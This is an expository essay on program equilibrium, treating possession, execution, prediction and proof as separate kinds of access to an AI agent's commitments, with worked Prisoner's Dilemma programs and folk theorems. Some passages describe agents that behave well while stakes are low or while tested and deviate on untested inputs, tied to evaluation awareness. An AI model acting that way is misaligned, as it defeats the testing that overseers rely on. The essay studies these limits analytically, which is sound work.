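# Degrees of legibility for an artificial agent's commitments

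## Four kinds of access to an agent, and how they come apart

An artificial agent is software that acts on someone's behalf, such as by bidding in an auction, trading shares, or negotiating for a client. When such agents deal with one another, each does better if it knows something about how the other will behave, and software can be examined in ways that people can't. The other side can get an agent's code from its owner, run a copy of the agent, study its past conduct, or check a mathematical proof about it. Writers on cooperation between agents often call all of this "transparency", but an agent can allow full access of one kind and none of another.

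### The Prisoner's Dilemma, commitments and program games

The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither sees the other's choice first. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3, which yields these payoffs (the row player's comes first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
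| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whether the other cooperates (3 instead of 2) or defects (0 instead of −1). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Both players end with 0 when both could have had 2 by cooperating.

A commitment is a binding restriction that an agent places on its own later behaviour so that others will respond to it. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, gives the example of the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel. The other driver has to see this happen, because a driver who removes the wheel unseen has bound himself without gaining any advantage.

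Under the rules of a program game, each player submits a program instead of an action, and each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs an action. If the players submit programs p and q, the actions are p(q) and q(p), and the payoffs are whatever those actions earn in the original game. A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs from which no player gains by substituting another. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) traces the idea to work by McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988 and Rubinstein in 1998. Its first example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 2. A player who submits anything else instead faces defection and gets at most 0, so mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium even though the payoffs are unchanged.

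### One delegate and four kinds of access

Caspar Oesterheld, who works on cooperative AI at Carnegie Mellon University, described a quite literal program game to Filan, in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*: a charity lets an AI system decide how much to donate to other charities, and publishes the code. Suppose there are two such charities, Ashby and Brook. A grant costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the recipient, so the payoffs are those of the table. Ashby delegates its decision to this program:

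```
delegate(other_program):
    if other_program contains "return D":
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

Here C means cooperating (making the grant) and D means defecting. The delegate is not clever. It defects against a copy of itself because its own text contains the words it searches for. But it is small enough to show what Brook might know about it.

Brook has *possession* if it holds the delegate's text. For a language model, the text corresponds to the file of weights, the numbers set during training. Possession alone doesn't mean that Brook has read the five lines, or even that it employs anyone who can.

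*Execution* means that Brook can run the delegate on inputs of its choice and see the output. Brook might feed in a draft of its own program, get D, remove the line that caused it, and get C on the next run.

*Prediction* is knowing what the delegate will do before it acts, with some stated accuracy and by any means. If Ashby's delegate has made grants to 19 of the last 20 charities that resembled Brook, Brook can forecast a grant with roughly 95 per cent confidence without knowing how the delegate works.

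*Proof* is a checkable demonstration that the program has a stated property on all inputs of a stated kind. For example, a short proof shows that the delegate defects on every input containing the words "return D". Every program text is finite, so the search for those words ends, and if it finds them, the next line returns D and the program stops. The proof covers infinitely many possible opponents.

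The exact wording of the property matters, though. "Defects against every program that contains these words" does not mean "defects against every program that defects", and the second claim is false for Ashby's delegate. An opponent can defect without containing the words by computing the letter that follows C in the alphabet and outputting it. Oesterheld recalled something similar from a tournament around 2014. Many entrants' programs searched their opponents for particular words, and the winner, as he remembered it, contained the right words and defected anyway.

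People easily confuse the four kinds of access, and early writing on AI safety treated them as one for convenience. Leskelä observes that when this writing described AI systems checking each other's source code, it often meant mutual interpretability, where each system can understand how the other reaches its decisions. The shorthand made sense when people assumed that advanced AI would rest on a few well-understood principles of intelligence, with an architecture elegant enough for a similarly capable agent to understand by reading it. Large neural networks do not fit that assumption, because someone can have every weight of a network and still understand very little about it.

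Leskelä allows that this could reverse. Capable systems might redesign themselves in more compact and readable forms because transparency would bring them gains from trade, in which case later systems would commit well even though early ones committed badly. Either way, she points out, being able to interpret an agent's decisions does not by itself mean being able to simulate the agent or verify what it will do in a particular negotiation. She describes the relation between interpretability and the sort of transparency that supports commitments as not well defined. Much of the difficulty comes from treating four kinds of access as one.

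### Why the four do not form a ladder

The four kinds of access do not, in general, form a hierarchy. Having the program's text does not guarantee being able to run it, being able to run it does not guarantee being able to predict it, and being able to prove things about it does not guarantee the other three.

Anyone who uses a commercial language model can run it but not read its weights. Customers send text through a remote interface and get text back, while the weights stay on the company's machines. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, give this as a standard case in which agents have only partial access to one another. It is less familiar but just as ordinary to be able to read a model without running it, as when someone has the weights of a large model but lacks the hardware. Even with the hardware, the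 weights are only part of the agent. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, model a present-day agent as a loop in which a language model reads its context, asks a computing device to run a program, and adds the output to the context before starting again. What the agent does on the tenth round therefore depends on everything the tools returned in the first nine. A rival who has the weights, but not the stored context or the tools, cannot rerun that agent on the inputs that matter.

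Possession does not bring prediction either. Leskelä points out that no human could take a snapshot of a salamander's brain and say what the animal will do next, and that even the nematode *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons and a published wiring diagram, is still mostly not understood after years of attempts to emulate it. The nematode is a slightly unfair example, since a wiring diagram does not give the strengths of the connections, so researchers arguably do not have the whole "text". *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a cleaner example, a program that checks in turn whether each even number above 2 is the sum of two primes and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not. A competent programmer can understand every line of this program, but nobody knows whether it will ever perform the forbidden action, because nobody has proved or refuted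 Goldbach's conjecture that every such number is the sum of two primes.

The same program shows that someone can have a program and run it without having a proof of how it will behave. Pérez-Acle ran it for up to a million steps, which covered every even number up to 2,000,004, and it did nothing forbidden. As a control, he wrote a similar program around a false conjecture, that every square is below one million, and it failed the same test at step 1,001. The test can therefore detect violations within the steps it runs, but it offers no evidence of the kind a proof would give about later steps. Messy code is not the cause, since *Non-Obfuscated Unprovable Programs & Many Resultant Subtleties* (2016) points out that programs can resist verification without any obfuscation.

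It is possible to predict an agent without reading its code or running it, as people do with one another. Oesterheld told Filan that he may have some vague model of how another person's brain works, but he has no source code and cannot "run" the other person. A forecast can rest on a track record or on how alike two agents are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies cooperation based on likeness and contrasts it with program games, where the programs see each other's code in full. Two copies of one language model are an obvious case of likeness, and Duclaux and colleagues mention agents that know little more about each other than that they come from the same model family. Neither basis provides proof, and forecasts from a track record have a weakness that more data cannot fix. Leskelä notes that if the stakes rise over time, most agents would prefer to be honest while the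 stakes are low, however they mean to behave once the stakes are high. The early record therefore looks the same whether or not an agent means to stay honest.

Someone who can run a program may still be unable to predict what it will do, for two reasons. First, the relevant input may not exist yet, as when Brook knows that the delegate will face some program next week but not which one. Second, the run may take too long. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right about what programs do in their first T steps must itself spend roughly T steps on some of them. For those programs, a party whose computer is no faster than the agent's learns the answer at about the moment the agent acts, so it observes the action rather than predicting it.

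We can also prove that a property of an agent holds against every possible opponent and still be unable to predict what the agent will do against a particular one. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) describe an agent that searches for a proof, up to some fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. They show in a few lines that no opponent can exploit this agent, because it never cooperates with a defector as long as the proof system proves only true statements. They also describe its mirror image, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Both programs were published, each a few lines long and with a proved guarantee, but what they would do against each other remained an open problem for four years. Duclaux and colleagues settled it for one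 particular proof system, in which the agent that demands proof of cooperation defects and its mirror image cooperates.

Finally, one can have proof without possession or execution through a zero-knowledge proof, a procedure in which one party convinces another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In the standard toy example, a colour-blind verifier has two balls, one red and one green but otherwise identical, and suspects that they are the same. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. The other party then says whether the verifier swapped them. Someone who can see the difference is always right, while a bluffer is right half the time and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row. The verifier ends up convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

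Ashby could do something of the same sort with code. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its delegate, a short string that in practice fits only that text. It then proves in zero knowledge that the program behind the fingerprint defects on every input containing "return D". Given standard cryptographic assumptions, any statement that has an ordinary proof short enough for a computer to check also has a zero-knowledge proof. Brook would come away knowing a property of code it has never seen and cannot run. Two limits are worth stating. Conviction here is overwhelming probability and not certainty in the mathematician's sense. And the technique hides a proof that Ashby already has; it does nothing to find one. (Whether the fingerprinted program is the one that later acts is another matter, and no less important.)

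### What the halting problem and Rice's theorem rule out

Several of these cases rest on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. It follows from Alan Turing's work in the 1930s that no general method exists for doing this. Suppose there were a checker, itself a program, that always reported correctly, in finite time, whether any given program stops. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own text, loops forever if the checker reports "stops", and stops if the checker reports "never stops". The checker is wrong about this program in either case, so no such checker can exist.

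Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. He showed that if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks, then no method can decide for every program whether it has the property. Cooperation is an example. For any program m, we can write a delegate that runs m and returns C if m stops. If a delegate that never answers counts as a defector, this one cooperates exactly when m stops. A method that could decide for every delegate whether it cooperates would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

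*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) assumes either that all programs halt or that a program that fails to halt is assigned a default action, such as defection. An actual umpire could not apply the default without a time limit, since determining whether a program will ever answer is the halting problem. The tournament that Filan entered had a time limit and disqualified programs that exceeded it.

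These theorems rule out a single method that handles every program in a general-purpose language, always finishes, and never errs. They don't show that nobody can prove anything about what software does, though people sometimes read them that way. If any of those conditions is relaxed, some proofs become possible. Ashby's delegate is a program in a general-purpose language, and a three-sentence proof established a property of it on infinitely many inputs. Pérez-Acle lists working systems that operate within the limits the theorems set. The eBPF verifier, which protects the core of an operating system from faulty extensions, admits only extensions it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are safe. With proof-carrying code, each program comes with its own proof, which the recipient only has to check.

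Completeness remains out of reach, and Pérez-Acle adds detail that the classical theorems leave implicit. Running a program will eventually expose any violation of a prohibition, but no method whose every verdict rests on finitely checkable evidence can certify every program that complies. The compliant programs that a checker misses need not be exotic or huge. For each of four simple, sound checkers, between 64 and 409 characters long, he built a harmless program that the checker would never certify, and each program was less than a thousand characters longer than its checker.

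Such programs hardly ever turn up in random code. Pérez-Acle drew 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and a test that ran each program for 128 steps caught all the unsafe ones. He concludes that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs, not typical ones. That helps someone screening ordinary software, but in a program game the other player chooses its program with money at stake and may know how the checker works. When Pérez-Acle generated programs to defeat each of eight checkers, the only checker that withstood them ran every program for the full time allowed. The others, which used less computation, failed every time.

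Limits on memory and running time make the question answerable in principle, because a program under such limits can do only finitely many things, but it remains hard in practice. Franco and Gershenson show that predicting whether an agent with tools will do something dangerous is decidable under these limits but PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving them. In their simplest example, the agent asks its computer to run one program and, if that program ever finishes, to run a dangerous one. The agent itself is trivial, so the difficulty lies entirely in predicting whether its tool, the computer, will finish running the first program.

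In the optimist's favour, a player who wants others to believe in its commitment has no reason to submit a program that defeats checkers. It will write one that is easy to prove things about, as Ashby could, and a cautious opponent can defect against any program it fails to verify. Critch and colleagues count it as an advantage of agents that demand proof that they reward other agents for being legible. The theorems become a problem when a verifier must judge programs whose developers did not care about verification or actively opposed it. Large neural networks are a difficult case because their developers were mostly pursuing other goals.

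### One run, one input

Duclaux and colleagues call simulation and provability two sides of the same coin, since running a program to the end proves what it does on that input. But no finite set of tests can rule out a special case for an untested input. Suppose Ashby adds a line to its delegate that returns D if the other program's text exactly matches the program Brook intends to submit. Brook can test the altered delegate on a thousand other programs, and every output will match the original's.

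Duclaux and colleagues conclude that an agent under black-box testing can deviate undetected on every input the tests leave out, so testing deters opportunism only where the agent cannot tell the real occasion from a test. They connect this with evaluation awareness, the tendency of some AI systems to recognise that they are being tested.

Brook can get around this in a one-shot program game, because the only input that matters there is the program Brook actually submits. Brook can run the delegate on that program, and one run is enough if the delegate is deterministic and its decision doesn't depend on a clock or stored memory.

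The trouble starts when both sides have the same idea. Let Brook's program be "run the other program on my text and copy what it does", and let Ashby replace its delegate with the same thing. To find out what Ashby's program does, Brook's program starts a simulation of it. The simulated Ashby program, in order to decide, starts a simulation of Brook's program, which starts a simulation of Ashby's, and so on down. No level ever returns an answer to the level above. Each program halts against a simple opponent, one that always cooperates for instance, and each is perfectly readable; only the pair never stops. (There is a cure, which gives each program a small chance of answering without looking.)

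### What must be known, how accurately, and by whom

The first question for a theory that relies on "transparent" agents is what the others must know about an agent: its text, its output on some input, a forecast, or a property that holds across many inputs. An argument that works for one of these can fail for another, as the two agents of Critch and colleagues show.

It also matters how accurately others know an agent's commitment. A proof or a completed run leaves little room for degrees of accuracy, but a forecast can be right 95 per cent of the time or 55 per cent, and a copy of an agent's code can be out of date. A commitment that would bring cooperation if observed perfectly might bring less of it, or none, if observed with slight errors.

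Access also differs by who has it. In a program game, the programs, not the players who wrote them, read each other's code at the moment of play. But the players need knowledge too. Critch and colleagues point out that it makes little sense to describe designers as being in equilibrium with one another if they cannot foresee the outcome of even a single encounter between their agents. A third party can also have access. Leskelä considers an arbitrator with far more computing power than the agents it serves, which would verify commitments that they cannot verify themselves. Other schemes depend on a mediator whose rule every player knows but whose random draws stay hidden.

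## The view that having the program's text is enough

Two programs can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma even if all they do with each other's text is compare it with their own. Possessing the text can therefore be enough for cooperation, although possession looks like the weakest of the four kinds of access, since someone can hold a program's text with no idea of what the program does. The economists and computer scientists who proved and then generalised this result do not claim that possession is enough for every commitment. Their theorems establish which outcomes can be equilibria of certain games, and anyone who holds the broader view has to argue for it from these results.

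### The program that cooperates with its own text

The early papers on program games, Oesterheld told Filan, all arrived at much the same program, the one that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself:

```
match(other_program):
    if other_program == my_own_text:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Howard showed in 1988 that the second line can work. He wrote a BASIC program that prints "Same Program" when given its own text and "Different Program" otherwise (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, *Program equilibrium*, 2013). Tennenholtz, in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), turned the idea into a general theory of games. He credits the insight to John von Neumann, who observed in the 1940s that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read.

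If the two charities, Ashby and Brook, both submit `match`, each gets 2, and neither can get more than 0 by submitting something else. Writing a cleverer program doesn't help, because the other charity's `match` doesn't analyze what the new text does.

Submitting `match` is also safe. When the texts differ it defects, which earns 0 or 3, so its owner can't end up worse off than under mutual defection. (Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, though. If Brook submits a program that always defects, nothing Ashby submits will earn more than 0.)

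On this view, having the text is enough because `match` only compares two files character by character, without running or analysing the other program. That comparison always finishes, so the halting problem doesn't arise, and neither does the endless regress of two programs that simulate each other. Predicting behaviour from the text is trivial, because a program with the same text does the same thing in the same situation, and `match` already specifies what it does itself when the texts agree. Nobody has to understand the text, either. If both charities attached the same unreadable neural network to `match` for their other business, the comparison would still work.

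### Which outcomes text comparison can support

Tennenholtz showed that the same method works in many games besides the Prisoner's Dilemma. His result is a folk theorem, game theorists' term for a result showing that almost any reasonable outcome can be an equilibrium. The best-known folk theorems concern games that the same players repeat indefinitely, where the threat of later punishment deters players from deviating. In a program game, comparing the programs' texts deters deviation in a single round.

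According to the theorem, the payoffs players can get in program equilibria are exactly those that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are *individually rational* if each player gets at least its minimax value, which is the payoff from its best reply when the others choose strategies to hurt it as much as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this value is 0, because the worst Brook can do to Ashby is defect, and Ashby's best reply is to defect too. Payoffs are *feasible*, in Tennenholtz's sense, if the players can produce them by each randomizing over its own actions independently of the others.

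To support a given outcome, all players submit the same text. It lists each player's part in the outcome and the strategies the others would use to punish that player. Each copy checks which player it is acting for and compares the other texts with its own. If they all match, it plays its part in the outcome. If one player's text differs, it plays its part in punishing that player.

The theorem covers lopsided outcomes as well as fair ones. If Ashby cooperates with probability *p* and Brook with probability *q*, Ashby's average payoff is 3*q* − *p* and Brook's is 3*p* − *q*. A shared text under which Ashby always cooperates and Brook cooperates half the time gives Ashby 0.5 and Brook 2.5. Both submitting this text is an equilibrium, because either of them would get at most 0 by submitting a different one.

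### Conditional devices and contracts that refer to each other

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) studies commitments in general, whether made through programs, lawyers or newspaper advertisements. It begins with two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. The paper solves this by letting each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on the resulting action. A shop can promise a definite price for each advertisement its rival might post, so every pair of advertisements yields one pair of prices. `match` has this form because it responds to the other program's text rather than its output.

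They also reach outcomes that Tennenholtz's construction misses. In one of their games, two players each choose to fight or relinquish:

| | Other fights | Other relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

The players would do best to toss a coin to decide who fights and who gives way, which gives each an average of 5. If they randomise independently, they sometimes both fight or both give way, and the most they can get on equal terms is 3⅛ each, when each fights with probability ⅝.

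Kalai and colleagues replace the coin with a lottery that the two players run jointly. Each submits a device containing a proposed joint plan, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the plans agree, the devices add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and use the remainder to pick the outcome, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. As long as one player draws its number evenly from the whole range, the remainder is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, and the other player can't bias the result. If the plans differ, each device plays its fallback, which its player has drawn from the strategy that holds the other to its minimax value. With these devices, every individually rational payoff in a two-player game is an equilibrium payoff, including those that require coordinated randomness.

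The commitments are also voluntary, since either player can decline to commit and choose an action that the other's device cannot detect. The paper describes what is mathematically possible and acknowledges that its devices may not be natural ones in real life. It leaves open what players could achieve with devices that others observe only in part.

Peters and Szentes (2012), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, ask what happens when players can write any contract that a formal language can express. One of their examples is a state tax law that exempts the residents of any state with a "reciprocal" agreement. A reciprocal agreement is itself one that exempts the residents of states with reciprocal agreements, so the definition is circular. A contract also can't quote itself in full, because the quotation would have to contain another quotation, and so on.

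Their remedy comes from mathematical logic. They assign every text a number, known as its Gödel code, and write a template with a blank: "Cooperate if the other contract is what you get by filling the blank in template number __ with that template's own number; otherwise defect." Filling the blank with this template's own number produces a contract that describes its own full text. No outside party needs to define "reciprocal", and the contract is finite.

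Peters and Szentes prove another folk theorem for the case where all players know each other's payoffs, using a single contract language for every game. They also prove the converse, that no equilibrium gives a player less than its minimax value, because a player can always offer a contract that leaves its own choice of action free. They note that Tennenholtz's argument had not ruled out equilibria below that value. When players have private information, contracts of this kind support fewer outcomes than a central designer could.

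### What an added comment does

Suppose Brook's programmer adds a comment to `match`, a note for human readers that the computer skips. The two programs' texts now differ, so both programs defect, and each charity gets 0 instead of 2. Howard noticed that even an extra space has the same effect. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, calls the equilibrium fragile and unlikely to occur in practice.

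The damage grows with the number of players. If half the charities in a country use one version of `match` and half use the other, each gets 2 when it meets a charity from its own half and 0 when it meets one from the other half. Their average payoff from a random encounter is 1, although they all adopted the program to cooperate.

The two versions differ in behaviour as well as spelling, a point Filan raised with Oesterheld about a similar pair. Ashby's version cooperates with Ashby's text and defects against Brook's, while Brook's version does the reverse. The program refers to its own text, so editing the text changes what the program does. Even a perfect test of behaviour would therefore not count the two versions as the same program.

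The programs therefore need a different condition. The obvious one, "cooperate if the other program has the same meaning as mine", cannot be checked in general because, as van der Hoek and colleagues point out, no method can decide for every pair of texts whether they define the same program. The researchers instead use a small language of decision trees, in which a program can cooperate on the condition that the other will cooperate, regardless of how the other is written. Even in this language, determining whether a set of programs has any consistent outcome is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

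Peters and Szentes can write a contract that responds to what another contract does and ignores how it is worded. They can do so because they require only that a contract be expressible in arithmetic, not that a computer be able to work out what it prescribes. A player who wants a program to carry out the contract is back with the original problem. (Programs that search for a proof of cooperation also tolerate differences of wording, at the cost of much more work than a comparison of files.)

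### Agreeing on a text, and the price of agreeing

Defenders of text comparison also reply, more practically, that the players can agree on a text. Kalai and colleagues compare the situation to an estate agent's office with many contracts on the shelf. Buyer and seller can each sign any of them, but the sale goes ahead only if both sign the same one. They would probably fail to do this without talking first, but they usually succeed after a short, non-binding conversation. Contract law also requires both parties to sign the same document, and people don't generally consider it hopelessly brittle for that reason.

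Programs can tolerate some differences in each other's text if a tool first converts both texts to a normal form, which is a standard way of writing a program. If `match` stripped comments and spaces from both texts before comparing them, Brook's added comment would do no harm. But both programs must use the same tool, so the charities still have to agree on one, and the tool removes only the differences its designers thought of. A complete normal form, which gives the same text to all programs that behave alike, is possible for simple programs. For example, a program that decides from *k* yes-or-no tests can be written as a table with 2^*k* rows, though twenty tests already require over a million rows. No program can compute a complete normal form for a general-purpose language, because comparing two normal forms would then decide whether any two programs behave alike, which is impossible.

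Agreement is hardest to reach where it would be most useful. Oesterheld observes that two parties may write their programs independently and at different times, and that the programs may do much more than play this one game. If owners update their agents every week, the agents would need a new agreement each time, unless the part that handles the commitment stays separate and unchanged.

The parties may also disagree about which text to adopt. Ashby prefers the text that gives it 2.5 and Brook 0.5, and Brook prefers the opposite. If each submits its favourite, the texts differ, so both programs carry out the punishment and both charities get 0. The problem is worse because, as the folk theorems show, a shared text can support many outcomes, which gives the parties more to bargain over before submitting their programs. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria demand a high degree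 of coordination for this reason.

The charge that text comparison is fragile is informal. The `match` equilibrium fully meets the usual standard, which is that no player gains by changing only their own program. Oesterheld recalled that a game theorist who saw his work at a conference found it strange that the field had no formal definition of the robustness its researchers wanted. Text comparison also has an advantage over the more tolerant approach of having programs run one another. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that programs using that approach cannot reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of random numbers.

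### When the players have secrets

Agreement on a text doesn't solve every problem. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) study players who know things about themselves that the others don't. In one example, adapted from the theory of war, Country 1 proposes a division of a disputed territory worth 1, and Country 2 accepts or fights.

Suppose, for example, that war costs each side 0.1, and that Country 2 wins with probability 0.8 if its army is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. War is then worth 0.7 to a strong Country 2 and 0.1 to a weak one, and each accepts any share at least that large. If Country 1 puts the chance of a strong army at 20 per cent, offering 0.1 gives it 0.74 on average, while the safe offer of 0.7 gives it only 0.3. Country 1 therefore makes the low offer, and Country 2 fights if it is strong. In that case, both would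 have preferred a split of 0.2 for Country 1 and 0.8 for Country 2, since war leaves them with 0.1 and 0.7.

The strong country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also find a weak point in its defences, which Country 1 could then attack. Without an inspection, Country 1 knows only that the weak point is in one of two places, and it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. So the strong country refuses the inspection and fights.

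Comparing texts does not help here. The two countries could submit identical programs that divide the territory according to the strength of Country 2's army, but that strength is an input to the program, not part of its text. If Country 2 merely reports its strength, a weak country will claim to be strong and collect 0.8 instead of 0.1. In *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, Forges (2013) found that conditional commitments without verified disclosure support only payoffs that are incentive compatible, meaning that no player could gain by misreporting what it knows, which rules out the peaceful division.

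DiGiovanni and Clifton add a second instruction to each device. Besides choosing an action, the device discloses its owner's private information to another player only if that player has submitted the agreed device. Players can withhold this information but cannot fake it. Country 2 would let its army be inspected only if the other country's device offers a strong opponent 0.8 and does not exploit the weak point. Each device responds to the other device and not to an actual disclosure, so neither has to wait for the other to disclose first.

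With such devices, the equilibrium payoffs are all those that are feasible and *interim individually rational*. The second condition means that each player, knowing only its own secret, expects at least what it would get if the others pooled their secrets without telling it and punished it together. Incentive compatibility is no longer required, so the peaceful division becomes an equilibrium. Feasibility is broader here than in Tennenholtz's theorem, because all the players can condition their actions on a common random signal.

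The text can also reveal too much. If an agent's code contains its private information, anyone who receives the code can read that information without disclosing anything in return. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy's code separate from the private data. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a sealed environment that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything another agent's device has refused to disclose. They present this as an ideal standard, and say that neither current AI systems nor human institutions have the transparency and ability to commit that it requires.

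Their devices recognise one another by exact identity, so they are as fragile as `match`. DiGiovanni and Clifton also build a version that runs the other programs to see whether they disclose and cooperate. To keep the programs from simulating one another forever, this version sometimes cooperates without completing the check, which a deviator can exploit slightly. If the chance of skipping the check is 1 per cent at each level of simulation and no player can earn more than 1, a deviator gains at most about 0.02.

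## The view that being able to run the program is enough

Adding a comment to the opponent's code makes `match` defect, but it doesn't affect a program that runs its opponent, because the output stays the same. Running the opponent also doesn't require understanding it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* recommends simulation for programs that are hard to interpret, such as large neural networks, about which a proof search may find nothing. Being able to run a program therefore looks like a good candidate for the kind of access that makes commitments count. The obvious obstacle is that if two programs each try to run the other, the simulations never end.

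### A program that sometimes answers without looking

Oesterheld stops the regress with one extra instruction. He calls his program the ε-grounded FairBot; `echo` will do here:

```
echo(other_program):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    otherwise:
        return other_program(my_own_text)
```

The last line runs the other program with `echo`'s own text as input and returns the resulting action. Suppose both charities submit `echo` with ε set to 0.01. Ashby's copy cooperates at once with probability 0.01. Otherwise it simulates Brook's copy, which has the same chance of cooperating at once and otherwise simulates Ashby's copy, and so on. The chance that the chain reaches *n* simulations is 0.99^*n*, which approaches zero as *n* grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. The chain averages (1 − ε)/ε simulations, or 99 here.

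Eventually one simulated copy returns C without running its opponent. The copy running it then returns C too, and so does each copy above that, up to the real program. Two `echo` programs therefore always cooperate, even though each cooperates unconditionally only one time in a hundred.

Cooperation also has to be in each charity's interest, and that limits ε. Suppose Ashby submits `echo` and Brook submits some program that cooperates with it with probability *q*. Ashby's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*. Brook receives 3 when Ashby cooperates and pays 1 when it cooperates itself, so its average payoff is

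3[ε + (1 − ε)*q*] − *q* = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*q*.

If ε is below 2/3, Brook's expected payoff rises with *q*, so Brook does best with a program that always cooperates with `echo`, as `echo` itself does. If ε is exactly 2/3, Brook gets 2 whatever it does. If ε is above 2/3, Ashby cooperates blindly so often that Brook does better to defect. Mutual use of `echo` is therefore an equilibrium exactly when ε is at most 2/3.

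Within that limit, a small ε costs time and a large one costs money:

| ε | Average simulations, `echo` against `echo` | A constant defector earns | `echo` earns against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The last column shows a real disadvantage compared with `match`, which never earns less than 0. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* also lists long run times among the program's weaknesses. If one run of a charity's program takes a minute, because the program calls a large model, an encounter with ε at 0.01 takes an hour and forty minutes on average. Oesterheld conceded to Filan that much of the back-and-forth accomplishes nothing, and suggested that a clever compiler could detect that both programs are `echo` and skip to the answer. That would work, but the compiler would have to analyse the code as well as run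 it.

`echo` is a version of tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The blind answer corresponds to the first round, and each simulation corresponds to looking at the previous round. Oesterheld shows how to turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs in the same way, and proves that the programs inherit properties of the strategies. For instance, a constant defector exploits tit for tat only in the first round, and it exploits `echo` only when `echo` gives the blind answer. The strategy must react only to the opponent's latest move, which rules out "repeat my last move if you cooperated, otherwise switch" because it also depends on the player's own last move.

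Filan thought it rather sad that the program also cooperates with opponents that cooperate unconditionally, when it could defect and earn 3. Oesterheld was less sure. The program gains nothing by cooperating with a rock that has "cooperate" painted on it, but another strategist may have chosen the unconditional cooperator on purpose. That strategist could pick at random from a list of programs in which the first always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, the third only with those that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that meets the first can't rule out that it is in a simulation run by the second, so defecting could lead the second to defect against it.

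*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that `echo` also cooperates with programs that require a proof of cooperation, so the two charities don't need to use the same method.

### Three or more players

With three players, the obvious extension of `echo` fails badly. Suppose each program answers blindly with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of the others. Each simulation can start two more, and for ε below one half, they multiply faster than the blind answers can end them. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that the process then finishes with probability at most ε/(1 − ε). With ε at 0.01, that is about 1 per cent, so about 99 per cent of encounters never produce an answer.

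A program sometimes needs to simulate only one of the other players. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where each cooperator gives every player 1 and each defector keeps 2 for itself, each program can cooperate outright with probability ε and otherwise simulate one of the others at random and copy its action. Universal cooperation is then an equilibrium as long as ε is at most 1/3. The programs don't have to identify who defected first, because a defection in reply hurts everyone.

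In other games, it matters who is to blame for a defection. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a game in which players 2 and 3 can each give everyone 3 or keep 8 for themselves, while player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may have defected unprovoked or in response to a defection by player 3. If player 1 punishes the wrong player, the 3 goes to the one at fault.

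Their solution is to give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program reads the sequence until it finds a number below ε, and the count of numbers before that one is its "round". In round zero it acts immediately. In any later round it runs all the programs in every earlier round, by giving them the same sequence with some numbers removed from the front. Because all the programs compute the same round number, the simulations can't go deeper than the number of rounds, and the process ends. Each program also has access to the whole history, including who defected first.

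The number of simulations still grows so fast, if a program repeats every one, that the expected running time is infinite for small ε. Most of the runs are duplicates, though, so a program that stores and reuses each result finishes in reasonable time.

With the shared sequence, the programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than its minimax value. These include payoffs that require the players to coordinate their random choices, so in this respect the result is broader than Tennenholtz's theorem about text comparison.

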